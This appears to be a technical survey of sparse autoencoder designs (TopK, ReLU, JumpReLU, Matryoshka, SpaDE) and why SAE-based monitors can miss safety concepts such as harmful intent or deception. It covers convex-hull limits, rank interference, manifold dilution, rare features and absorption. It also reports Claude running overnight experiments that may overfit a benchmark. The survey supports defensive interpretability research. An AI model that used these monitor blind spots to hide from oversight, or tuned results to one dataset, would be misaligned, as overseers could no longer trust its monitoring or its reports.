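TopK's pyramids arise because it selects latents by rank. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling a model activation doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged, so the same latents fire for a faint signal as for a strong one. TopK can then separate concepts by direction but not by size, though learned offsets loosen this rule. TopK also assumes that concepts have equal dimension, because it allows $k$ active latents for every concept. A concept that varies in 30 independent ways takes about 30 active latents to rebuild, while a concept with a single direction takes one. BatchTopK can give different tokens different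 numbers of latents, so it should have less trouble with concepts of unequal dimension, but Hindupur and colleagues did not test it.

### Tests on clusters, grammar and images

Hindupur and colleagues trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs at a range of sparsity levels on four kinds of data. The simplest was a set of clusters of points in a plane, some near the centre and others further out. A straight line can separate an outlying cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. They scored latents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on an outlying cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. A latent scores 0.5 if, for example, it fires on every point in the cluster but two thirds of the points it fires on are outside it. TopK scored about the same on both clusters, and not very well on either. Its receptive fields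 were more flexible, but training did not fit them closely to the inner cluster.

The second dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK's reconstruction error on a cluster fell below 20 per cent of the cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stayed below that level for nearly all clusters, because they activated more latents for higher-dimensional clusters. But when the researchers allowed more activity overall, latents in these two designs began to fire together across different clusters.

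The other two tests used activations from trained networks. The first network was a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, and the concepts were parts of speech. TopK needed a different $k$ for each part of speech to bring the error below 5 per cent, and the F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU also peaked at different sparsities. The last test used DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, and Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU varied from class to class.

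To show that a better match between design and data helps, Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures distances instead of inner products:

$$z = \text{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\, d(x)\big), \qquad d_i(x) = \|x - w_i\|_2^2$$

Each SpaDE latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and its score rises as the input gets closer to that point. The sparsemax function turns the scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and sets the lowest to zero. The number of active latents can vary with the input, and each receptive field is a region around a prototype. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 score of 1 on both the inner and outlying clusters, the parts of speech, and four of the ten image classes. SpaDE also learned latents for details in the photographs, such as hands, fins and church windows.

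Hindupur and colleagues offer SpaDE as an illustration and don't claim it is the best design. It can split one concept among overly specialised latents, as it did with one synthetic cluster. Their tests also used only mutually exclusive concepts, a serious limitation for language models. A single token's activation can represent deception, legal vocabulary and French at once, and is roughly the sum of their directions. Deception in a French contract may therefore lie far from deception in an English recipe, and a distance-based design could need a prototype for each combination of concepts.

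### A concept surrounded by others

Zhang and colleagues give exact conditions for when flat boundaries can separate concepts. They define a concept as a set of data points. The set's convex hull, in a plane, is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A single ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else if and only if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of all the other points.

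Suppose that harmful requests form a cloud in the middle of a map, with medical questions to the north, crime fiction to the east, news reports to the south and history to the west. The convex hull of the four neighbours includes the middle, so any straight line that keeps all the harmful requests on one side also leaves at least part of a neighbour there. A single latent that catches every harmful request will therefore raise false alarms on at least one neighbour, such as crime fiction. Four latents can isolate the harmful requests if each has a boundary that cuts off a different neighbour, because all four then fire together only in the middle.

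By the second theorem, a finite set of ReLU latents that must all fire can isolate a concept if and only if no other points lie inside the concept's convex hull or arbitrarily close to it. If harmful requests form a ring around medical questions, no such set can isolate them, because each latent fires on a half-space, and any half-space that contains the ring also contains its centre. This limit applies only to monitors that require every latent to fire. A monitor that raises an alarm when any one of several latents fires could cover the ring piece by piece.

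A latent with poor precision may still provide one boundary of a good detector that combines several latents. An engineer who keeps only the latents that perform well alone could discard it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight clusters in a plane and reported the best of ten training runs. For a surrounded cluster, the best single latent in a ReLU SAE had an F1 of 0.405, and a group of seven scored 0.887. In a TopK SAE, a single latent scored 0.441 and a group of three scored 0.958. One latent could in principle separate an outlying cluster, and some SAEs learned one that did so perfectly. But in another ReLU SAE, the best single latent for that cluster scored 0.475 and a group of three scored 0.996. A concept may therefore need several latents because of its position or because training happened to place the boundaries badly.

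They found a similar pattern with ten image classes and with sentences from Yelp reviews, sorted by star rating. For 13 of these 15 concepts, a group of latents gave the best ReLU result, though the gains from grouping were sometimes small. Grouping three ReLU latents raised the score for one-star reviews only from 0.541 to 0.590. For 12 of the 15 concepts, a single TopK latent gave the best result from either design. Zhang and colleagues suggest that competition between latents gives a TopK latent extra boundaries.

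Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of an unlisted concept. They left all pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, out of SAE training and then looked for latents that detected it. A single TopK latent had reached an F1 of 0.98 when the tench was included, but the best group of latents reached only 0.80 without it. For ReLU, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74, and the lower score combined a precision of 0.94 with a recall of 0.61. Latents learned from other classes could therefore partly detect a new one, but someone who checked only whether the ReLU alarms were correct would not have noticed that 39 per cent of the tench pictures were missed.

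### Possible boundaries and learned ones

The theorems concern what an encoder could do if someone chose its directions and offsets freely, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they do not show whether training finds the solution. Their own results suggest that it often doesn't. On Imagenette, a linear classifier trained with labels reached an F1 of 0.998 on its training data, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for TopK and 0.752 for ReLU. The classifier had the advantage of labels. But its score means that nearly perfect flat boundaries existed, and the ReLU SAEs had not learned them. This weakens one of Hindupur and colleagues' conclusions. They put the uneven scores of ReLU and JumpReLU on the same ten classes down to differences in linear separability, but a failure of training could produce the same pattern. (Zhang and colleagues used DINOv3, a newer model,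 so the comparison is indirect.)

A test on a language model supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 ReLU and TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B for latents that matched the first letter of a token, using 168,964 tokens. The model's activations contain this information, since a linear probe identified the letter with 95.8 per cent accuracy. For each SAE and letter, the researchers chose the most specific latent that fired on at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. At least 70 per cent of the tokens it fired on began with that letter in only 5 per cent of cases (9 per cent for TopK and 2 per cent for ReLU). More often, the latent fired on almost all of the letter's tokens, but on 2.7 times as many tokens overall as it should have. The latent for *b*, for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The SAEs had learned something like "this letter is near the start", which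 a person would easily mistake for the intended concept.

Concepts in large models may also be surrounded less often than the synthetic examples suggest. In a plane, three neighbours are enough to enclose a point. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, it takes at least 2,561, unless the neighbours share a smaller subspace with the point. A few tight clusters in unrelated positions would hardly ever enclose it. Related concepts may well share a subspace, but two-dimensional pictures exaggerate the problem.

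### Rank interference

Competition among TopK latents can also cause a failure that doesn't depend on whether boundaries are flat or curved. In what Zhang and colleagues call rank interference, a latent has a positive score but outputs zero because too many others score higher, as happened to the score of 0.9 on token A in the earlier example. At a realistic quota of 50, a latent for harmful intent might rank 31st on a short, plain request and be active. On a token in a long document about law and medicine, where more latents score high, the same score might rank 55th, and the monitor would read zero.

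Rank interference can also remove false alarms. For a fixed set of scores, the number of errors changes in a simple way:

$$\text{errors}_{\text{TopK}} = \text{errors}_{\text{positive scores}} + \text{true cases silenced} - \text{false alarms silenced}$$

For example, a latent might have a positive score on 80 of 100 true cases and on 40 harmless tokens, giving 20 misses and 40 false alarms, or 60 errors in total. If competition then silences the latent on 10 of the true cases it caught and on 30 of the false alarms, the total drops to 40 and precision rises from 67 to 88 per cent, but recall falls from 80 to 70 per cent. Overall accuracy would improve, but the latent might be worse at monitoring for rare and serious cases.

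Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect in the Gemma SAEs. They looked at tokens on which a more specific latent fired but the general latent for a letter did not, which is typical when one concept contains another. In TopK SAEs with a quota of 20, the general latent had a positive score on 85 to 96 per cent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random latent. So it was usually responding to the token, but competition kept it from firing. Unlike the latent ranked 55th in the example, it seldom missed the quota by only a few places. With quotas of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger quota would not have helped.

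ReLU did not solve the problem in this setting. When the general latent in a ReLU SAE was inactive, its pre-activation was by definition zero or negative, yet it still ranked in the top 0.3 to 3 per cent of all latents. So some trace of the concept survives in the pre-activations of both designs. A monitor could read those directly, but it would have to handle the interference that the activation function normally removes.

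### Concepts that fill several dimensions

The discussion so far has treated each concept as either present or absent, but many concepts also take different values. For example, the day of the week has seven values, which lie around a circle in a model's activations. Researchers call such a curved, low-dimensional arrangement a concept manifold, and an SAE has to represent it with straight directions.

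A circle of radius 1 shows the difficulty. If only one latent may fire at a time and the error must stay below 0.1, it takes 32 latents, spaced evenly around the circle. If two may fire at once, four latents that point up, down, left and right can rebuild every point exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Take a concept that fills $d$ dimensions, has strength $t$ and varies freely over at least a small region. If at most $k$ latents may fire for it at once, and $k$ is less than $d$, the number of decoder directions $N$ needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ satisfies

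$$N \;\geq\; C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With $k = 1$ and $d = 5$, halving the permitted error multiplies this lower bound by 16. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the problem disappears, and $d$ directions are enough if activations may be negative.

In an experiment with synthetic data, Dalili and Mahdavi halved the quota of a TopK SAE from 64 to 32. The number of latents that accounted for 90 per cent of a 16-dimensional concept rose from about 32 to about 647, while the number for a four-dimensional concept stayed near eight. The new quota was still larger than the 16 dimensions of the bigger concept, but all the concepts present in an input share the quota.

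The L1 penalty encourages fragmentation even when the quota isn't an issue. To rebuild a point at strength 1 that lies halfway between two latents at right angles, each latent needs an activation of about 0.71. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of these activations, about 1.41. An extra latent pointing straight at the point would need an activation of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, under their assumptions, adding such a latent always lowers the best achievable L1 loss, even though the first two could already rebuild every point. They note that this doesn't prove TopK training must fragment concepts.

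In practice, all the common designs seem to spread a concept manifold across many latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents covers the whole manifold. In shattering, separate latents cover separate stretches. In dilution, many overlapping latents cover the manifold together, and no small group is enough. The SAEs mostly showed dilution, and rebuilding a manifold took far more latents than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that tracked the decade. The designs divided the space around the days of the week differently, with flat boundaries for L1 and angular ones for TopK, but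 none represented the days with a compact group of latents.

A monitor that tracks only one of these latents covers only part of the concept. If the strength of a threat formed a manifold, for example, one latent might fire for moderate threats but not for severe ones. Monitoring a group of latents would help, if its members can be identified. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tended to fire together or to exclude one another, after adjusting for how often each fired. Without using labels, they recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

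Other researchers have changed the design so that a group of directions switches on or off together. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested three such designs on mixtures of known manifolds. The best-matching group explained between 93 and 97 per cent of a manifold's variance, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi tested their version on GPT-2 small by picking the latents that best detected a family of concepts, such as weekdays, and using them to predict which member was present. Predictions from their design were right 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent for BatchTopK, the best of the ordinary SAEs. However, their design's reconstruction was slightly worse, and written descriptions were less accurate at predicting when its groups would fire than when ordinary latents would.

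Training can also miss solutions that grouped designs allow. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found that a manifold often ended up split between two groups, even when the data contained no misleading correlations. They then gave the SAE groups of different sizes to match concepts of different dimensions. A solution with a lower loss existed, but training did not reach it with any of the four selection rules they tried, because moving a concept to a better group would have temporarily raised the loss. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) explores whether labelled objects in images can guide the grouping, but this makes SAEs partly dependent on labels, and they are attractive for discovery because they don't need them.

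### Refusal as a safety concept with several directions

Hindupur and colleagues cite refusal, along with the related features of hypothetical narrative and role-playing, as evidence that safety concepts can have several axes. They draw on *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studied how safety training changed the activations of Llama 3 8B. It found that one dominant direction governed whether the model refused. Smaller directions represented features such as a fictional frame or an assigned role, and could strengthen or weaken the dominant one.

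*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. If a latent points exactly along one category's direction, an equally strong refusal along another category's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the first, gives the latent only half the score. A threshold between the two scores would then set the latent to zero for the second refusal. Using published JumpReLU SAEs, Joad and colleagues found a core of latents shared by many categories and a long tail specific to a few. A monitor for refusal in general should therefore combine several latents.

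The evidence that refusal has separate directions is good but has limits. When Joad and colleagues pushed the model's activations along one of these directions, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose in much the same way whichever direction they used. Removing the direction for safety refusals largely stopped those refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Refusal thus has more than one component, but flat boundaries can handle several directions, which are not the same as a curved manifold or a surrounded concept. Refusal is also something the model does, so we may learn little from its geometry about harmful intent in a user or deception by the model.

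Neither Hindupur and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a safety concept, so nobody can yet infer from their results which design would miss one. An engineer can partly check this by training a linear probe for the concept. If the probe isolates the concept on new examples, a suitable half-space exists, and a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary that lacks the concept could have represented it but didn't learn to. The probe must be tested on new examples because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 64 points, whatever their labels. Joad and colleagues estimated each direction from that many prompts, 32 with the behaviour and 32 without.

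## Rare concepts in tests where the true answer is known

Bal could not tell whether the unmatched concepts in GPT-2 small lacked a latent, because their true directions were unknown. Synthetic data removes this doubt because the experimenters choose the true feature directions, and how often and how strongly each feature occurs. They add up the active features to make artificial model activations, train an SAE on them, and compare its dictionary with the true directions. They can also vary one property at a time, such as how rare a feature is.

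### Why training neglects rare features

Suppose an SAE has no latent for a feature that occurs on a share $p$ of tokens with strength $s$, and that the feature's direction is at right angles to everything in the dictionary. The reconstruction then misses by $s$ on each of those tokens. Averaged over all tokens, the omission adds

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = p\,s^2$$

to the squared error. A feature that occurs once per million tokens therefore contributes 10,000 times less to the loss than an equally strong one that occurs once per hundred. To contribute as much, it would have to be 100 times as strong.

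An optimal SAE with enough latents would still represent the rare feature. A JumpReLU SAE, for example, incurs the penalty $\lambda$ only on tokens where the latent fires, so a latent for this feature lowers the average loss by $p(s^2 - \lambda)$, which is a gain whenever $s^2$ is larger than $\lambda$, however small $p$ is. Rarity matters because latents and training time are limited. A dictionary with room for only 4,096 separate features minimizes error by representing those with the largest $ps^2$. A latent for a rare feature also has few tokens to learn from. In 500 million training tokens, a once-per-million feature occurs about 500 times and a once-per-hundred feature 5 million times. With 4,000 tokens in a batch, the rare feature appears in one batch out of 250, and in the other batches its latent responds only to interference from other features. The training algorithm Adam partly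 offsets this by rescaling each weight's updates by the size of its recent gradients, but it doesn't add examples of the feature.

A strong feature can contribute more to the loss than a weak one even if it is rarer. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) uses synthetic features that include a rare, strong group, present in 2 per cent of samples at a strength of 1.0, and a common, weak group, present in 20 per cent at a strength of 0.2. By the formula above, each rare feature contributes 0.02 to the loss and each common one 0.008. Under BatchTopK's shared quota, the rare, strong features can also take places that the weak ones would otherwise fill. The concepts most at risk are therefore those that are both rare and weak.

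### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on vectors of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 true features with random directions. On average, 20 features were active in each vector, independently of one another and at strengths around 1. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the average number active. A feature counted as recovered if at least one decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it.

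The tests covered TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a Matryoshka SAE, which combines the BatchTopK rule with a loss that also trains the first part of the dictionary on its own. The data came in two versions, one with equally frequent features and one with a long tail of frequencies, from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000.

| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
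|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

With long-tailed frequencies, the three weaker designs still reached an explained variance of about 0.71, although almost all the features they recovered were frequent ones. The score could be this high because the most frequent 9 per cent of the features account for about 60 per cent of all activity, and the most frequent 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. TopK could therefore miss more than half of the features and still reconstruct its input almost as well. If the designs had recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the rarest feature recovered would have occurred about once in 40 samples for BatchTopK and about once in 1,100 for TopK.

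Rarity can't explain the result for equal frequencies, because three designs failed even though no feature was rarer than the rest. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues cite older research on dictionary learning showing that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right directions. But TopK recovered nearly all the features from the same data, so training could find them. The researchers suggest that TopK's simpler rule may make training more stable. Its success can't be due to a better fit between its quota and the data, because the number of active features varied from sample to sample and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adjust to that variation.

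These data are also crowded, which limits what we can learn from the test about detection. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value. If 20 other features are active, their overlaps with an absent feature typically add up to a false reading of about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1$, or 0.45, compared with a true signal of about 1. With the alarm level at 1, even a latent with exactly the right direction would flag more than 1 per cent of the samples that lack the feature. For a feature that occurs once in 10,000 samples, that means over 100 false alarms per occurrence.

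Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's lead carries over to language models, partly because TopK SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, like the other designs, scored only slightly better than versions with partly random weights. They also acknowledge that the features in their test occur independently, unlike concepts in language.

### A benchmark with related features

The SynthSAEBench data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are less crowded and have more structure. The 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample, so the same calculation gives a typical false reading of about 0.21 of a feature's strength. Trees contain 10,880 of the features. Within a tree, a feature can occur only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and siblings never occur together. There are also weaker correlations among the features generally. Nominal frequencies range from 40 per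 cent of samples to one in 2,000, so even the rarest features are far more common than the rarest in Korznikov and colleagues' data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They did not include plain TopK. Their Matryoshka SAE has the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2, \qquad m \in \{128,\, 512,\, 2048,\, 4096\}$$

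where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. The first 128 latents contribute to all four terms, which encourages them to represent frequent, general features. The last 2,048 contribute to one term only.

A matching-pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time. It starts with the model activation as the remainder, $r_0 = x$, finds the latent $\ell$ whose decoder direction $d_\ell$ has the largest inner product with the remainder, and subtracts that latent's share:

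$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_\ell \cdot r_t)\, d_\ell$$

It then repeats the search on what is left until it has made $k$ selections. This makes two similar latents less likely to fire for the same part of the signal than in TopK, which picks all $k$ latents at once.

The benchmark scores detection by treating each latent as a detector for the true feature nearest to it in direction, calculating F1, and averaging over the latents. A second score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report these results at two sparsity levels:

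| Design | F1 at L0 20 | F1 at L0 25 | MCC at L0 20 | MCC at L0 25 | Explained variance at L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.583 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

Of the five designs, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst F1, so an engineer choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error would have picked the worst detector. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions and traced the mismatch to interference. As the features overlapped more, explained variance fell for every other design but rose for matching pursuit, even as matching pursuit's F1 and MCC dropped. Its more flexible encoder was apparently fitting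 the overlaps.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally well, as one would expect since both end up using thresholds, though JumpReLU did slightly worse at high L0 for reasons the researchers could not identify. The choice of L0 mattered much more. Five extra active latents per sample lowered the F1 of both designs from 0.82 to 0.73, because a higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision. Whoever trains the SAE therefore partly decides the tradeoff between false alarms and misses before anyone sets an alarm level.

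Probes trained with labels on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE. The comparison somewhat favours the probes because each had its own tuned threshold, whereas a latent counted as a detection whenever it was above zero.

A follow-up post by Chanin, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, suggests that better training can close this gap. Chanin let Anthropic's model Claude run experiments on the benchmark overnight, which raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.95, and with some hints from Chanin it reached 0.97 within another day. One of Claude's changes adds a second pass through the encoder. The SAE rebuilds the activation, feeds the error back through the encoder, and adds 0.3 times the result to the scores before selecting the active latents again. Another change, which Claude took from a paper on rare concepts, gives extra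 weight to the samples with the largest errors, but helped very little. Chanin has not confirmed any of the gains on language models, where the second pass seems to break the SAE at a strength of 0.3. He also suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to this dataset.

### Features outside the score

These F1 scores all exclude features that have no latent, which make up at least three quarters of the benchmark. The excluded features are probably mostly the rarer ones, because an SAE gains most by covering the most frequent quarter, which supplies about 25 of the 34 features active on a typical sample. A dictionary could miss all the other features and still score 1.0. The probes do not test the rarer features either, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them only on the 4,096 most frequent ones.

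Features that lack a latent of their own also mix into the decoder directions of the existing latents, even when every latent fires exactly when it should. To find out how well 4,096 latents could do with a perfect encoder, Chanin trained a decoder on the true firings of the features and reached an MCC of only about 0.87.

### Signals of uneven strength

In the standard benchmark, a feature has roughly the same strength each time it occurs, with an average between 4 and 5 and a standard deviation usually below 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs on data with standard deviations as high as 10, and F1 and explained variance fell for every design. They attribute this to faint occurrences looking just like interference from other features. Part of the drop may also come from how they generated the data, because they set negative draws to zero. At the widest spread, about a third of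 all occurrences would have no strength at all, so no detector could find them.

The L1 design had the highest MCC in this setting, although it has the lowest in the table above. The researchers don't know why, and the better match in direction did not keep its F1 from falling. The reversal is a reason to be cautious about the standard ranking, because many safety concepts probably vary widely in strength. Harmful intent can range from a slight hint to an explicit request.

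JumpReLU needed changes to its training setup to be competitive. With the default settings from Anthropic's recipe, about 200 of its 4,096 latents (roughly 5 per cent) were dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar numbers on GPT-2 small, so the problem is not limited to synthetic data. They greatly reduced it by starting the thresholds at 0.5 instead of 0.1 and making the initial decoder directions longer. Adding the loss term that TopK SAEs use to revive dead latents helped further. The JumpReLU scores in the table come from this adjusted version, and a run without these changes could lose more features.

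### Two rankings on the same benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and their ranking seems to contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. They scored recovery by mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), the average similarity between a feature and its closest match. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.644, JumpReLU 0.441, BatchTopK 0.322 and Matryoshka 0.309. With 100 active latents, the scores in the same order were 0.825, 0.499, 0.489 and 0.375. Matryoshka came last both times but had the best F1 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests.

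TopK's first place does not conflict with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, because they did not test plain TopK. The two groups also disagree less about Matryoshka than it seems. The large lead Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for Matryoshka was in F1, which Korznikov and colleagues did not report for this benchmark. On direction alone, both groups found it slightly behind BatchTopK at an L0 of 20, by 0.007 in one case and 0.013 in the other. It overtook BatchTopK on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's direction measure at an L0 of 25. Matryoshka lost most clearly with 100 active latents, far above the range Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested.

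The two direction scores are not on the same scale. MCC averages over as many pairs as there are latents. MMCS, if it follows the definition of recovery in Korznikov and colleagues' smaller experiment, averages over all the true features, including those without a latent. Take an SAE with 4,096 latents and an MCC of 0.75. A feature without a latent would still have a similarity of about 0.13 with its nearest latent, purely by chance. The average over all 16,384 features would then be

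$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.75 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.13 \approx 0.29$$

which is close to the 0.32 and 0.31 that Korznikov and colleagues report for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The same dictionary could thus look fairly good on one measure and poor on the other.

However, the dictionary was probably wider than 4,096 latents, because one of that size could not reach TopK's score of 0.825 if the average runs over all features. A single direction can average a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with four directions at right angles to each other. The benchmark has four times as many features as 4,096, and they are nearly at right angles, so 4,096 latents could not average much more than 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues don't state the width for this test. They say only that they kept the settings of their smaller experiment, which had one latent for every feature.

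If so, the two groups were measuring different abilities. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested which design makes the cleanest detectors when there are too few latents for most features to get one. Korznikov and colleagues tested which design finds the most features when there are enough latents for all of them, which bears more directly on rare concepts. Matryoshka could do well on the first test and badly on the second because its loss gives extra weight to whatever the early latents can represent.

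Differences in training could also have contributed. The first block contained 128 of the 4,096 latents (3 per cent) in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's Matryoshka SAE, but half the latents in Korznikov and colleagues' smaller experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also added a term to revive dead latents within each block, which improved the results most at low L0. To settle the matter, someone would have to train plain TopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same widths, with equal tuning, and report both detection and coverage of all the features.

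### From synthetic features to safety concepts

For a monitor, the relevant frequency is how often the concept appears in the SAE's training text. If harmful intent occurs once per million tokens in ordinary web text but once per thousand in a collection of conversations with malicious users, training on the conversations instead multiplies the concept's contribution to the loss by 1,000. Neither synthetic study tested this, but it follows from the formula if the concept is equally strong in both sources. An engineer could therefore reduce this kind of blind spot for a known concept by training on text where it is more common, without changing the activation function, but it is harder to find such text for a danger nobody has thought of.

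Rare concepts can still be recovered. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), Chen, Sheen and colleagues developed a training method that adjusts each latent's offset to control how often it fires, so that latents neither die nor fire all the time. They proved that it recovers every true feature when the data follow their statistical model and meet certain conditions, such as each data point being a non-negative mixture of only a few features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds, in theory and in synthetic tests, that ordinary SAEs generally fail to recover all the features unless very few are active at once. A feature is therefore harder to learn if it is rare, but easier to learn if the other features are rare too, because they interfere less.

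Nobody knows how crowded the activations of a real model are, so it is unclear which synthetic test is the better guide. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their test, SynthSAEBench, as a minimum standard, arguing that a design that fails when concepts really are straight directions is unlikely to work in a language model. That argument is weaker for Korznikov and colleagues' smaller test, where features may interfere with each other more than they do in a real model. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers. By the earlier calculation, it would need about 100 equally strong features on a single token to match the interference in SynthSAEBench, and about 460 to match that in Korznikov and colleagues' data.

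Language models provide little direct evidence. The deception latents that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet show that a concept can get a latent even if it is uncommon in ordinary text, but not how many equally rare concepts went without one. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty to make latents more consistent, includes a small check on frequency in a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B. It measured how often the latent for a token's first letter failed to activate because a more specific latent activated instead. This was no more common for rare letters. The rates for Q, J and X were below 10 per cent, and across all 26 letters the rate rose slightly with frequency, if it changed at all. But even Q begins far more tokens than a typical safety concept would appear on, and the check covered only letters that already had a latent.

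## Concepts that contain or accompany one another

The silent first-letter latents in that check are an example of absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. It can happen whenever one concept implies another. Fraud is always harmful, for instance, so a dictionary with a clean latent for each concept would have to use both on every fraud token. An SAE can save one of them by folding the harmful direction into the fraud latent and keeping the general "harmful" latent silent on fraud. The reconstruction stays exact, but a monitor that watches only the general latent misses every case of fraud. (Fraud is only an illustration here. The main experiments used the first letters of words, and none of them tested fraud or any other harm.)

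### How a general latent goes silent

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and proved that it lowers the training loss. In terms of the fraud example, let $h$ and $f$ be the directions for "harmful" and "fraud", each of length 1 and at right angles. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
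|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $h - \delta f$ | $h$ |
| Fraud | $f$ | $f + \delta h$ |

On a harmful token without fraud, the model activation is $h$, and only the harmful latent fires. On a fraud token it is $h + f$. The harmful latent then fires at $1 - \delta$ and the fraud latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,h + (f + \delta h) = h + f$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. But the activations add up to $2 - \delta$, so the L1 penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the harmful latent is silent. The proof allows the fraud latent's decoder direction to grow longer than 1. If training fixes its length, the fraud latent has to fire at 1.41 under full absorption. That is still cheaper than the total of 2 without absorption.

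Absorption also lowers the training loss in other designs. JumpReLU applies a fixed penalty to each active latent, so absorption removes the harmful latent's whole penalty once $1 - \delta$ falls below that latent's threshold. TopK has no penalty, but it limits how many latents can be active, and absorption frees one of those places. If the limit is one latent per token, separate latents for $h$ and $f$ leave one of the two directions out of the reconstruction of a fraud token, for a squared error of 1. With one latent for $h$ and another for $h + f$, the error is zero. The harmful latent can be silent without a different encoder direction, because its score on a fraud token is 1 and the combined latent's is 1.41. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that silent general latents in TopK SAEs usually had a positive score.

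Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four true features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, an L1 SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only together with a general one, the general feature's latent fired only if the specific feature was absent. A BatchTopK SAE with 12 true features showed the same pattern.

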